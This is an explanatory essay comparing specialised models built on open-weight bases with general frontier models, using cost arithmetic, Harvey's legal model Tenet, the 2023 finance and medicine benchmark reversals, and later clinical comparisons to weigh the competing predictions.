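# Will specialised open-weight models displace general frontier models?

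## What is being compared and what displacement would mean

Companies use large language models, which are AI systems that read and write text, to write software, answer customers, review contracts and do other office work. They can get one in two main ways. They can pay to use a general model, built to handle almost any task, that a laboratory such as OpenAI or Anthropic runs on its own computers. Or they can download a model that its developer has published, train it further on their own kind of work, and run the result. The published models improved quickly in 2025 and 2026, and people who build and buy AI now disagree about whether specialised versions of them will displace the leading laboratories' general models.

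For years Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms, sent its customers' work to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In 2026 it introduced Tenet, a legal model it made by further training Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had published. OpenAI is an investor in Harvey, but Harvey designed Tenet to displace OpenAI's models in its own product, according to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*. Harvey has not yet made the switch, and its *Tenet Research Preview* lists the move from research to production as a next step.

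### The terms

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose trained weights are publicly released for anyone to download, inspect and modify, as Meta said in August 2026 it would do with one of its models (Fortune, 2026). People can use a closed model only through its owner's service.

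Open-weight does not mean open source. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) points out that the developers of these models do not necessarily publish the training data, source code or training methods, and that some of their licences restrict commercial use. For example, Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, noted in July that Kimi K3's licence restricts companies that sell access to models as a service. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 or anything derived from it commercially.

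Inference means running a trained model to get answers. Suppliers charge for it by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word or part of a longer one, with separate prices for what the model reads (input) and what it writes (output). GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*). At those rates, a request that contains a 50,000-token contract and returns a 2,000-token answer costs 48 cents. The bill grows quickly when a model works as an agent, taking many steps on its own and using tools. In Harvey's training tasks, a single attempt at a legal assignment could run past 1,000 turns and use hundreds of thousands of tokens.

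Companies can use an open-weight model without owning the machines it runs on. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), and few companies will want to buy hardware for that. Only about 104 billion of the parameters are active at a time, in a design called a "mixture of experts", which has nothing to do with expertise in law or medicine. By late July, seven hosting firms offered K3 through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, and Willison found most of them charging about the same price, $3 per million input tokens. So the customer of an open-weight model may well be renting too, but can change hosts or bring the model in-house and still have the same model.

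Developers first train a model to predict text from an enormous collection. All later training is called post-training. It includes fine-tuning, where the model learns from examples of the wanted behaviour, and reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the good attempts. A base model is the existing model a company starts from. For example, Kimi K3 is the base model of Tenet. A specialised model has had further training for a single task or field.

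The last term, the harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, files and instructions. Interconnects' essay *What comes next with open models* describes an AI system as a mix of weights, tools and harness, in which the weights supply only part of what the system can do. Harvey's own tests support this. On Mercor's benchmark of corporate lawyers' work, the ordinary Kimi K3 had a published score of 58.8% but scored 67.5% in Harvey's harness, with no change to the weights. The same harness raised the score of Anthropic's Fable 5 by 7.7% and lowered that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by 4.2%. A gap of a few points between two models may therefore come from the harness rather than the models themselves.

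### Open or closed, general or specialised

Models differ in who can get the weights (open or closed) and in what their developers trained them to do (general or specialised). All four combinations are on the market or close to it, but people often contrast "open" with "frontier", as if every open model were a narrow specialist and every closed one a generalist.

GPT-6.2 Astra is a closed, general model. OpenAI describes it in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* as its "new frontier model for your hardest projects", where "frontier" means among the most capable of its time. Customers use it through OpenAI's products or its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model.

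Kimi K3.1 Pro and Muse Spark Open are both open, general models. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and can run on two Apple desktop computers. Its licence has limited commercial terms, which let many developers use it free. Open models are not weaker by definition. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. These are Moonshot AI's own figures on a single test, and GPT-6.2 Astra has since replaced GPT-6 Astra.

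Tenet is a specialised model built on an open base, Moonshot's K3. Calling it a "specialised open-weight model" can mislead, because Harvey keeps Tenet itself proprietary. A law firm that uses Tenet through Harvey will depend on Harvey much as it would depend on OpenAI for a closed model. K3's openness benefits Harvey, which can alter the base and choose who runs it. Harvey also says it wants to let law firms build and own specialised models, which would give them some of that benefit.

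Astra for Law is a closed product that OpenAI made by adding a legal search index and instructions for legal analysis to GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research* (Riley, 2026) describes it as "not a new model". The specialisation is in the harness and the weights stay general, so by the definition above Astra for Law isn't a specialised model, though it competes with specialised models for customers such as Harvey. OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) lists Harvey among the companies that will be able to build on the product, which puts Harvey on both sides of the supposed contest.

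General and specialised models are harder to tell apart than open and closed ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more post-training, which Moonshot says covered hundreds of fields at once, with financial research among the areas that improved most. Harvey's Tenet is also built from K3, with further training in legal work. A general model today is to a fair extent a model with many specialisms, which is one reason to doubt that a specialist model can count on facing no competition in its field.

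### Four meanings of displacement

People who say that one kind of model is displacing another may mean that the first gives better results on some task, handles a larger share of the tokens, or collects a larger share of the money. They may also mean that it takes over directing the work: receiving the request, splitting it into steps, deciding which model does each step and judging what comes back.

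A hypothetical insurer shows how much these can differ. It uses a general closed model for all its claims work, at an average of $10 per million tokens. Each month it uses 900 million tokens to read forms and medical reports and 100 million for planning, hard decisions and letters. The insurer then trains a small open-weight model that does the reading exactly as accurately for 50 cents per million tokens. A year later, with money to spare, it adds a fraud check that uses another billion tokens a month on the general model.

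| Month | Tokens, specialised model | Tokens, general model | Bill, specialised model | Bill, general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0 | 1,000 million | $0 | $10,000 |
| After the small model takes over reading | 900 million | 100 million | $450 | $1,000 |
| After the insurer adds the fraud check | 900 million | 1,100 million | $450 | $11,000 |

In the middle row the specialised model has 90% of the tokens and 31% of the spending. It has not produced better results, and the general model still directs the work. By the last row it has 45% of the tokens and 4% of the spending, and the general model's supplier earns more from this customer than it did at the beginning. Yet the small model still does all the reading, so on that one task the displacement is complete. (The figures leave out the cost of training the small model, which would make the saving smaller.)

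A specialised model can also perform better without noticeably changing use. Suppose the insurer trains another model to judge whether a flood claim falls under an exclusion, and it beats every general model at this. If such claims take two million tokens a month, neither share changes noticeably. Control can shift separately too. The insurer could have a specialised model manage the queue and call the general model only for difficult claims, and most of the money might still go to the general model's supplier.

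Both ways of directing the work already have supporters. Interconnects favours a future in which closed frontier models run the agents and use small, cheap open models as tools. Harvey describes the opposite for its own product. It has trained models for narrower legal jobs, such as reviewing thousands of documents, and its main model can hand work to them.

Because the meanings differ, much of the evidence in this debate supports weaker conclusions than it seems to. Gillin cites figures from Vercel, whose gateway passes developers' requests to many models, showing that open-weight models rose from 7% of its token traffic in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. That is a large shift, but the figures count tokens, which favours cheap models, and they include general open models such as Kimi K3 as well as specialised ones.

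### The three positions

One camp holds that specialised models built on open bases will take over most commercial work, because they can match or beat general models at a given job for less money. Another holds that general models will replace specialised ones, because each new general release will do the specialised jobs well enough to make separate training a waste. A third expects general models to plan and handle the hard cases while cheaper specialised models do the repetitive, high-volume work.

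The obvious dispute is over quality, and the harder question is how long a lead in quality lasts. Extra training seems to help, since Tenet did better than plain Kimi K3 on Harvey's own tests. But better base models appear quickly. Moonshot unveiled K3 in July 2026, when Fortune (2026) described it as the largest open-weight language model available, and had published the weights of a stronger successor by early November. A company that specialises a model therefore has to consider whether it can afford to repeat the work each time a better base model or general model appears.

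The camps disagree about what to count as cost. Price per token is a poor guide to total cost if one model uses three times as many tokens as another or needs a person to correct its work. Open models are also not always cheaper per token. By Willison's prices, OpenAI's smaller closed model, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs $2 per million input tokens, less than the $3 that most hosts charged for Kimi K3 in July.

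Both sides of the argument over data agree that much of what matters in law or medicine is not on the public web. Supporters of specialised models infer that the firms holding this information will have the advantage. Interconnects instead predicts that closed laboratories will gain large leads, because they have the money and scale to train models in fields where others cannot easily copy them.

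Supply is another point of dispute. A business that uses a closed model must accept its owner's prices and terms, while one that builds on an open model depends on somebody continuing to publish good ones. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, asks who will pay for that. He observes that volunteers can write open-source software with little more than their time, but training a large model takes expensive hardware and energy. The last point of dispute is how much work has already moved, which depends heavily on whether one counts tokens or dollars.

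Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, thinks self-interest on all sides has largely taken over the discussion. Open models threaten the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia, which sells the chips, stands to gain if training is spread among many companies too weak to design their own. In September 2026 it also paid nearly $13 billion for Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Artzi adds that academics cheer for open models because their research, including his own, depends on them. He says he has deliberately left Google out of the discussion.

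## The case that specialised open models will take over

The people who have made the fullest case for specialised open models would profit from them, though that does not make their argument wrong. They argue that most of what businesses want from AI is narrow work repeated thousands of times, which does not need a model that can do everything. Open-weight models, they say, are now good enough to start from, and a company that does the work every day can train one better than an AI laboratory can because it knows better what a good result looks like. They add that once the company has its own model, nobody can raise the price or cut off access.

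Anyone can test whether open models are good enough, and whether a company's own training improves them, by giving two models the same claims forms and counting the errors. It is harder to tell whether most work is narrow, because that depends on how companies divide it up, and they may divide it differently once models can take on longer jobs.

### Narrow work and small models

In Gradient Flow's *Specialized AI Is Getting Easier to Build*, Ben Lorica describes most companies' AI work as sorting, extracting facts, forecasting, choosing tools and repeating the same workflows. People told him that specialised models had improved results on well-defined tasks by 10 to 30 percentage points. He doesn't name the companies or the tasks.

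*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues in detail that small models are powerful enough for the language work inside agents, suit it better than large models do, and are "necessarily more economical" for the vast majority of it. It counts a model as small if it fits on an ordinary consumer device and answers one user fast enough to be useful, which in 2025 meant most models under 10 billion parameters. The researchers write in their own names, but they work at NVIDIA, which sells the chips that run these models and software for customising them.

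The argument starts from how an agent uses a model. Developers write long prompts and a good deal of code to keep a general model to a few jobs, such as turning a customer's message into a refund request. Ordinary software then reads the answer, and one misplaced field can break the process. A small model that has learned a single format may therefore produce it more reliably than a general model that has learned many. An agent can also call a different model at each step, so a company can replace the model used for one kind of call and leave the rest alone. Each call leaves a record of the request and response, which the company can use to train the replacement.

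Belcak and colleagues answer the usual objection that, among models of the same generation, the larger one does better at any language task, however narrow. They say the studies behind this belief compare models with the same internal design and ignore the option of fine-tuning the small model for the task. They add that a small model is cheap enough to run that it can reason for longer before it answers, and that agents break complex problems into parts so simple that a large model's broader understanding adds little.

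That last answer depends on who or what splits up the work. If programmers have split an insurance claim into twelve fixed steps, small models can do those steps. If a general model does the splitting, it still directs the work, and if it can handle the whole claim itself, there may be no small steps left to hand over. In a letter that NVIDIA published in July 2025, Alexei Novikov raised a version of this objection, writing that more and more people regard large reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, as a genuine alternative to agents with set workflows. Belcak replied that small models can reason too, within specialised tasks, which is a fair point as long as the tasks stay specialised.

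The claim about cost is also less certain than "necessarily" suggests. The paper estimates that running a 7-billion-parameter model takes a tenth to a thirtieth of the energy, computation and time needed for a model with 70 to 175 billion. But an idle machine costs nearly as much as a busy one, and it is harder to keep a machine busy with a model that does one job for one company than with a general model that serves thousands of customers. The company also has to pay people to maintain its model. Belcak and colleagues accept that this objection is valid and that "the jury is still out".

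So the argument fits a company whose calls recur in large numbers and which may lawfully keep records of them. For such a company the paper gives a procedure for moving an agent's calls to small models:

1. Log every call the agent makes, apart from its conversation with people, including the prompt, the response and the use of tools.
2. Once there are 10,000 to 100,000 examples, remove personal and other sensitive data.
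3. Group similar calls to find the jobs that recur, such as summarising one type of document.
4. Pick one or more small models for each job, judging them on ability, licence and the hardware they need.
5. Fine-tune each one on the examples for its job. Distillation, in which the small model learns to imitate the large one's answers, can help here.
6. Retrain from time to time on new records, and retrain the router, which decides where each call goes.

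"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" also estimates how many calls specialised small models could handle in three open-source agents. The estimates are 60% for MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40% for Open Operator, which automates workflows, and 70% for Cradle, which operates a computer through its screen. These are judgements about what the calls involve, not measurements from running the agents with small models.

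Even if the estimates are right, most of the money could still go to suppliers of general models. If all calls are the same size, and small models take 60% of them at a twentieth of the cost, a $100 bill falls to $43, of which $40 still goes to the general model's supplier. NVIDIA has itself described the paper's position more mildly than the title does, with large models kept for situations where their general abilities are indispensable. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey of the research, also makes small models the default and reserves large ones for tasks such as safety-critical judgement and reasoning across very long texts.

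The NVIDIA argument is about model size, which is separate from openness. OpenAI sells a smaller closed model, and Harvey built Tenet on a very large open one. The case for open models in particular has to rest on the quality of the open bases, the knowledge companies hold, and ownership.

### Open bases and private knowledge

The case is fairly strong on quality. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated in September that open models trail closed ones by about four months. The best open model was three points behind the closed leader on an index of general ability, at 60% of the price. Mozilla also says that either kind of model is good enough for tasks that would take a skilled person less than eight hours. However, Mozilla campaigns for open source, and in measurements of this kind a model usually counts as able to do tasks of a given length if it succeeds about half the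 time, well below what an insurer would want. Still, reading a claims form takes a person minutes, and a four-month lag matters little for work like that.

Charles O'Neill works for Baseten, which trains and runs specialised models for other companies. In *The Michael Scott Paper Company of AI* (2026), he uses "intelligence ceiling" for the share of valuable work that a model can automate so cheaply and well that a company would be irrational not to use it. He argues that most valuable work is out of reach without specialisation. Handling insurance claims, for example, requires knowledge of the insurer's policy wording, the state's rules and the client's history, which more general intelligence doesn't supply. In his experience, an open model with under 80 billion parameters, trained on a client's claims, beats GPT-5.2 on that client's work. He says general training takes a model "from 0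 to 70" and specialisation takes it "from 70 to 95". He gives no test results for either claim, and the 70 and 95 are not scores on a particular scale.

According to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Mensch says proprietary AI models give labs a front-row seat*, the hedge fund Bridgewater and the startup Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned an open Qwen model on Bridgewater's own investor evaluations. The model reached 84.7% accuracy on financial documents, against 78.2% for the best general model. The two companies ran the test themselves, and both have products to sell.

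A general model can use information it was not trained on, which is a gap in O'Neill's reasoning. An insurer can put its policy wording in the prompt, or let the model search for it. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) describes a case where this was not enough. C3 AI, which sells business software, has an internal programming system that does not appear in public training data. When general models could only look things up, 11% of their answers passed C3's coding test. With agents and tools, about 60% passed, but responses took roughly two minutes. This left room for training, though how much will differ between companies and will shrink as general models get better at using what they read.

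Harvey has the most ambitious plan here. It wants law firms to "own their intelligence", and it sells the software in which they would use it. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Trains Open Source Models To Encode Law Firm Workflows* (2026), Harvey has begun trials with firms to train open models on how they handle some complex matters, including how they work with particular long-standing clients. Artificial Lawyer, a trade news site, doubts that firms have much to encode. Rivals can copy contracts once they circulate, and experts told the site that most finished legal work offers no lasting protection from competitors. The way one firm handles one stream of work for one client may be special, however.

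Tenet's results don't settle this, because Harvey trained it on synthetic tasks, public legal data and material from paid experts, with no customer data. Its gains over plain Kimi K3 are evidence that legal training helps, but a closed laboratory could buy or make the same sort of material. Harvey came closest to testing private knowledge in a smaller experiment, in which a model with 27 billion parameters studied about 100 million tokens of an invented firm's files. The model then searched those files about as well as leading general models, at a tenth of the cost per query.

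### Owning the model

Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French laboratory Mistral, bases his case for open models on control. According to *Mistral CEO* (Stan, 2026), he wrote in July that suppliers of closed models now insist on keeping customers' data and gain "immense leverage" over their businesses. He says that once a company connects a model to its internal information, the supplier can learn from that information, and that suppliers have a record of competing with their most successful customers. Stan notes that Mensch offered no evidence that suppliers use customers' information to choose whom to compete with.

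Palantir, which sells data software to companies and governments, uses the slogan "Controlling your weights is controlling your fate", according to The Decoder. Fireworks AI, which helped Harvey train Tenet, complains in *Own Your AI* that closed laboratories rent the same intelligence to everyone, "including your competitors".

All three sell the kind of product they describe. Mensch's advice would lead companies to Mistral's own products, including Forge, which trains models on a company's internal records. Investors valued Fireworks at $17.5 billion in July for its business of training and running custom models, according to Fireworks AI's *Fireworks Raises a $1.5 Billion Series D* (2026). The Decoder adds that Mistral can't match the strongest general models on performance, which gives it a reason to emphasise control instead.

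The argument is partly right, because nobody can take back weights that a company already has on its own machines, or change how they behave. But this protection comes from the weights being open, so a company that runs Kimi K3 without further training has it too. A company can also specialise without open weights. Lorica reports that Reddit trained its moderation model through an Amazon service, starting from Amazon's own Nova models. O'Neill thinks the big laboratories will specialise models badly, because they organise themselves around one enormous training run and specialisation takes many small projects inside customers' businesses. But the laboratories could change how they work.

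Ownership can also be incomplete. Harvey's revenue runs at more than $350 million a year, according to The Next Web, far above the $20 million threshold in Kimi K3's licence. If Harvey's product counts as selling access to a model, Moonshot keeps some control over it. An owner also needs staff who can keep the model up to date. Most people with experience of building training environments work inside a handful of laboratories, according to *Rent the frontier model, own the one trained on your work* (Neely, 2026), which summarises the investor Matt Turck's milder proposal to rent general models and own smaller ones.

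### The charge that specialised models go stale

According to Artificial Lawyer, legal technology companies had earlier given up on training their own models because they expected general ones to become good enough to make the effort pointless. Forrester says in *The market is finally making fine-tuned models happen* that the moment for fine-tuned models has now arrived, after years of vendors announcing it.

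C3 AI offers the most direct reply to the charge. It has rebuilt its specialised model five times, each time taking a stronger open base model, training it further on its own code and then applying reinforcement learning. It found that switching to a better base improved results significantly even when nothing else in the process changed. On this view, progress in open models also improves the specialised models built on them. Lorica draws a similar lesson from Thomson Reuters and others, arguing that the "model factory", meaning the data, the tests and the people, outlasts any one model. Mistral AI's *Mistral Forge* likewise promises continuous adaptation instead of a single round of training.

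This answers only part of the objection. C3's results compare its new specialist with its old one, but a customer choosing between suppliers cares how the new one compares with the best general model, which has also improved. The reply also assumes that better open models will keep being released.

O'Neill replies that progress in general models will not close the gap, because the missing knowledge exists only in customers' records. He adds that reinforcement learning works for anyone with good data and well-designed rewards, so whatever improves general models will improve specialised ones too. He concedes the hardest work, such as new scientific research, to the leading laboratories, at least for a while. In his account, specialised open models win once they can handle about 90% of economically valuable work.

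That percentage refers to the work companies pay for now, divided roughly as they divide it now. If companies start to hand over whole projects, the hard part that O'Neill concedes could grow faster than the specialists' share. Harvey is already planning for some of this. In a post on X that Artificial Lawyer quoted in June, its co-founder Gabe Pereyra wrote that the company's models would learn to ask "frontier models or human partners" for help, as a senior associate would.

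## The case that general models will absorb the specialists

If Harvey's legal model has to rely on a frontier model for hard cases, a law firm may wonder why it shouldn't send everything to the frontier model. People who expect general models to win think most customers will do roughly that. They argue that tasks that look narrow usually aren't, that each new general model improves in every field at once, and that specialised models need retraining just to keep up. If some kind of specialising proves worthwhile, they add, the large laboratories can do it themselves. They can also point to 2023, when general models beat expensive specialised models for finance and medicine soon after companies had built them.

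### How narrow is a narrow task?

Daniel Miessler, a security specialist who writes about AI, gives labelling email as an example of a job that looks specialised but isn't in *Why I Believe in SOTA Models Over Custom Ones* (2026; "SOTA" means state of the art). He argues by analogy with people. Smarter and more experienced people do such a job better because they draw on general experience as well as the particular skill.

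Suppose a company wants every incoming email marked urgent, routine or junk, and a supplier writes that it is "happy to pick this up again after the 30th". A small model trained on the company's old labels marks the email routine because it is friendly and contains no request. An experienced office manager marks it urgent, because the contract expires on the 30th and suppliers tend to write like this when they have found another buyer. The company can put the contract date in any model's prompt, but a model is more likely to learn how people behave in negotiations from training on a wide range of text than from labelled emails.

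Miessler expects the best general models to keep getting cheaper, with smaller versions that stay general and get the company's information in the prompt. He expects some of these to be open. He objects to narrow training, not to cheap or open models, and he doesn't conclude that companies will always pay for the most expensive one.

How far this goes depends on how many emails are like the supplier's. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* covers a similar job, sorting patients' online requests to a hospital. A model with 0.1 billion parameters, trained on the hospital's own requests, did better than the general Qwen2.5-7B and the medical HuatuoGPT-II, neither of which had seen the hospital's data. The researchers describe the job as following the hospital's administrative logic, and say the larger models did worse because they overthought requests or invented categories. They acknowledge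 that the comparison was uneven. Neither of the larger models was near the frontier, either. Still, in a lot of office sorting the organisation decides what the right label is, so general knowledge doesn't help much.

### Rising scores and retraining

The claim that general models improve in every field at once has decent support. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how models rank on 17 benchmarks. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73 (1 would mean identical rankings). It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. So a model that ranks high in one field usually ranks high in others, whether or not its developer was aiming at them. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that a single "general capability" factor accounts for about half the variation in scores, which leaves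 half that it doesn't explain. The correlations also reflect how laboratories chose to build their models, so they don't show how far someone could improve a model in one field by training hard for it.

Specialised models, meanwhile, do not improve on their own. tianpan.co's *Your Fine-Tune Is a Fork You Have to Maintain* (2026) compares a fine-tuned model to a private copy of somebody else's software. Making the copy is cheap, but each time the original changes, the copy's owner has to redo the private changes or fall behind. Companies that fine-tune models tend to budget only for the first training run.

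The blog's main example is OpenAI, which announced in May 2026 that it was winding down its service for fine-tuning its models. It says it will restrict new training jobs on 6 January 2027. According to a notice a customer quoted in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, models that customers have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base model. Losing the service is a real setback, but it affects people who specialised a closed model. The decision may even push some customers towards open base models, because it removes one of the easier ways to specialise a closed one.

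Laboratories can still train their general models in specialist fields. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, observes that post-training now depends more on giving a model experience than on having it copy a stronger one. Lambert writes Interconnects and works on open models, so he has no obvious reason to favour closed ones. Experience costs money because somebody has to build the practice tasks and graders. A large laboratory can pay for practice in law, medicine and accounting, put it all into one model and spread the cost over every customer, whereas a legal specialist has to recover its costs from lawyers. Moonshot did much the same when it trained K3.1 Pro in hundreds of fields. But a laboratory can only use material that it can buy or make, so O'Neill's point about customers' private records still applies.

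### What "The Bitter Lesson" does and doesn't imply

People who distrust specialised models often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). In it, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, describes a pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their knowledge of a problem into a program, which helps in the short term. Then progress stalls, and a method that uses far more computation overtakes it. In 1997, a computer that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, overtaking programs built on human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical systems that did more computing outperformed those built on knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving as computation gets cheaper.

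Sutton was writing about general *methods*, not predicting that general models will beat specialised ones. The winning chess program he cites played only chess, on special hardware. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are both learning in his sense, and a company that trains an open model on 100,000 graded insurance claims is using computation to learn how to handle claims. Nothing in the essay counts against that. The company also benefits from the enormous amount of computation used to train the base model.

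The essay does count against specialising by hand, such as with long prompts full of house rules or workflows that programmers have cut into fixed steps. For example, OpenAI made o1-ioi, a specialised version of its o1 model, for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. It relied partly on strategies people had designed for choosing which programs to submit. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI's report on the work, describes how the next model, o3, got better results without them, using strategies it had learned through reinforcement learning.

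Specialisation in the field continued after o3, however. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a pipeline built for these contests: a large collection of problems, synthetic reasoning examples, fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning with rewards from running the code. The team also used the 2025 olympiad to tune another version specifically for 2026. Nearly all of this work relies on learning from computation.

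Sutton allows that built-in knowledge "always helps in the short term", and his argument concerns a somewhat longer period than a typical research project. An insurer that wants a claims tool for the next two years may not mind if general models eventually outperform a specialised one.

### The reversals of 2023

In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg described a 50-billion-parameter model it had trained from scratch (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, *BloombergGPT*, 2023). The training collection held 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion of general text. The team wrote that results from earlier specialised models showed that general models "cannot replace them". *FinGPT* (2023), which presents a rival open project, puts the cost of training at $2.67 million and warns that such a model goes out of date quickly because markets change.

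OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month. In *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested it on eight sets of financial tasks, with no financial training and at most 20 worked examples in the prompt. They also tested small models that each specialised in one task. Most of the scores are F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed and wrong answers. The last row is accuracy.

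| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the tone of financial news | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Judging tone towards a particular company or topic | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Sorting commodity headlines | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Identifying how two named things are related | not tested | 47 | 56 |
| Answering a chain of questions about company reports | 43 | 76 | 61 |

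GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks on which both were tested. Li and colleagues took BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's paper instead of running the model, and their version of the headline task used different labels, so I would not rely on the four-point gap there. The gaps of 35 and 33 points on two other tasks are too large for these differences in testing to explain.

The last column weakens the case that general models are beating specialists across the board. Small models trained for a single task clearly beat GPT-4 on headlines, names and relations, and roughly tied with it on tone. GPT-4 was well ahead only on tasks that needed several steps of reasoning. Li and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning was still a leading option for more complicated extraction tasks.

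BloombergGPT had also done well against models of its own generation. It scored 75 at judging tone towards a company or topic, while BLOOM, a general model with 176 billion parameters, scored 53. Financial training had helped, but less than the step up to GPT-4, whose advantage Li and colleagues tentatively attributed to its size.

In medicine the specialist was Med-PaLM 2, which Google had made by further training its general PaLM 2 model on medical questions. It scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 with a simple prompt scored 81.4%. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, got GPT-4 to 90.2% without changing its weights. Nearly all of them worked at Microsoft, OpenAI's close partner. Their method, Medprompt, works like this:

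1. GPT-4 writes out its reasoning for each question in a training set, and the software keeps only the cases where it reached the right answer.
2. For each new question, the software finds the five most similar stored ones and puts them in the prompt with their reasoning.
3. GPT-4 answers five times, with the multiple-choice options in a different order each time, and the most common answer wins.

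Raising accuracy from 86.5% to 90.2% cut errors by 27%. To check that they hadn't tuned the method to the test, Nori and colleagues had set aside a fifth of the questions in each of nine medical datasets, and GPT-4 did slightly better on those than on the rest. The method improved scores by about as much on exams in law, accounting and other subjects. The researchers cautioned that multiple-choice exams are a poor guide to medical practice, and that they couldn't rule out GPT-4 having seen some of the questions in training.

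GPT-4 lost to the specialist model with a simple prompt and beat it when it could consult a store of solved medical questions. This is stronger evidence against the need for medical training than against the need for medical data. The two systems also had different base models, since the specialist was built on PaLM 2, and Nori and colleagues couldn't add medical training to GPT-4 to see whether it would do better still. They thought prompting and medical training might well help each other.

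### Medical comparisons since then

Later work has separated whether medical training improves a base model from whether the resulting model beats the best general model, a distinction missing from the 2023 papers. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks and scored each by its average win rate against the others. Closed general models scored highest. But MedGemma 27B, which Google made by giving its open model Gemma 3 27B medical training, had a win rate of 50%, compared with 46% for the original, and the smaller Gemma also improved with medical training.

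In the same data, a specialised model lost part of its advantage to a newer general one. Baichuan-M2, a medical model, comfortably beat Qwen 2.5, the general model it was built on. A newer general Qwen model of about the same size then scored slightly higher on questions with checkable answers (55.9% to 55.2%), though Baichuan-M2 still led on open-ended ones (47.6% to 41.3%).

Other tests have mixed results. In *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (2026), which used new photographs of wounds, ChatGPT scored 72.5% and Claude 62.1%, ahead of the medical models, and MedGemma did no better than ordinary Gemma 3. In *MEDSYN* (2026), medical models averaged 64.1% on diagnoses in cardiology and respiratory medicine, against 60.0% for closed general models, but the general models were more consistent across specialties. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical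 decision support* found general models mostly ahead, but cautions that the models differ in age, size and overall ability as well as in medical training, so a general model's win isn't evidence that the training was useless. The same caution applies to BloombergGPT and Med-PaLM 2.

The most heated dispute concerns OpenEvidence, a specialised tool that many American doctors use to look things up. In June 2026, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone published a study in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed OpenEvidence (Spichak, 2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*). The study used 500 benchmark questions graded by AI models, then 100 real clinical questions graded by physicians who didn't know which system had written each answer. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, alleging that the team had wanted its technology for a competing product, but Oermann stands by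 the work.

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite soon afterwards. In the study, 149 physicians compared pairs of unlabelled answers to 620 real questions, each in the physician's own specialty. On accuracy, OpenEvidence won 25 percentage points more of its comparisons than it lost. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as many as they lost, and GPT-5.5 lost 21 points more than it won. OpenEvidence ran the survey and emailed 12,000 physicians to recruit the 149, about half of whom already had OpenEvidence accounts. OpenEvidence also led among physicians without accounts, but by a smaller margin.

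Feng and colleagues point out that their questions came from OpenEvidence's users, while the NYU questions came from a hospital's ChatGPT system. Each type of product did better on questions that people had chosen to put to that type, and doctors may well ask them different things. Adam Rodman, a physician who took part in neither study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. Because OpenEvidence is a finished product, neither study can separate the effect of specialised weights from that of its sources and search.

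### How much of the history still applies

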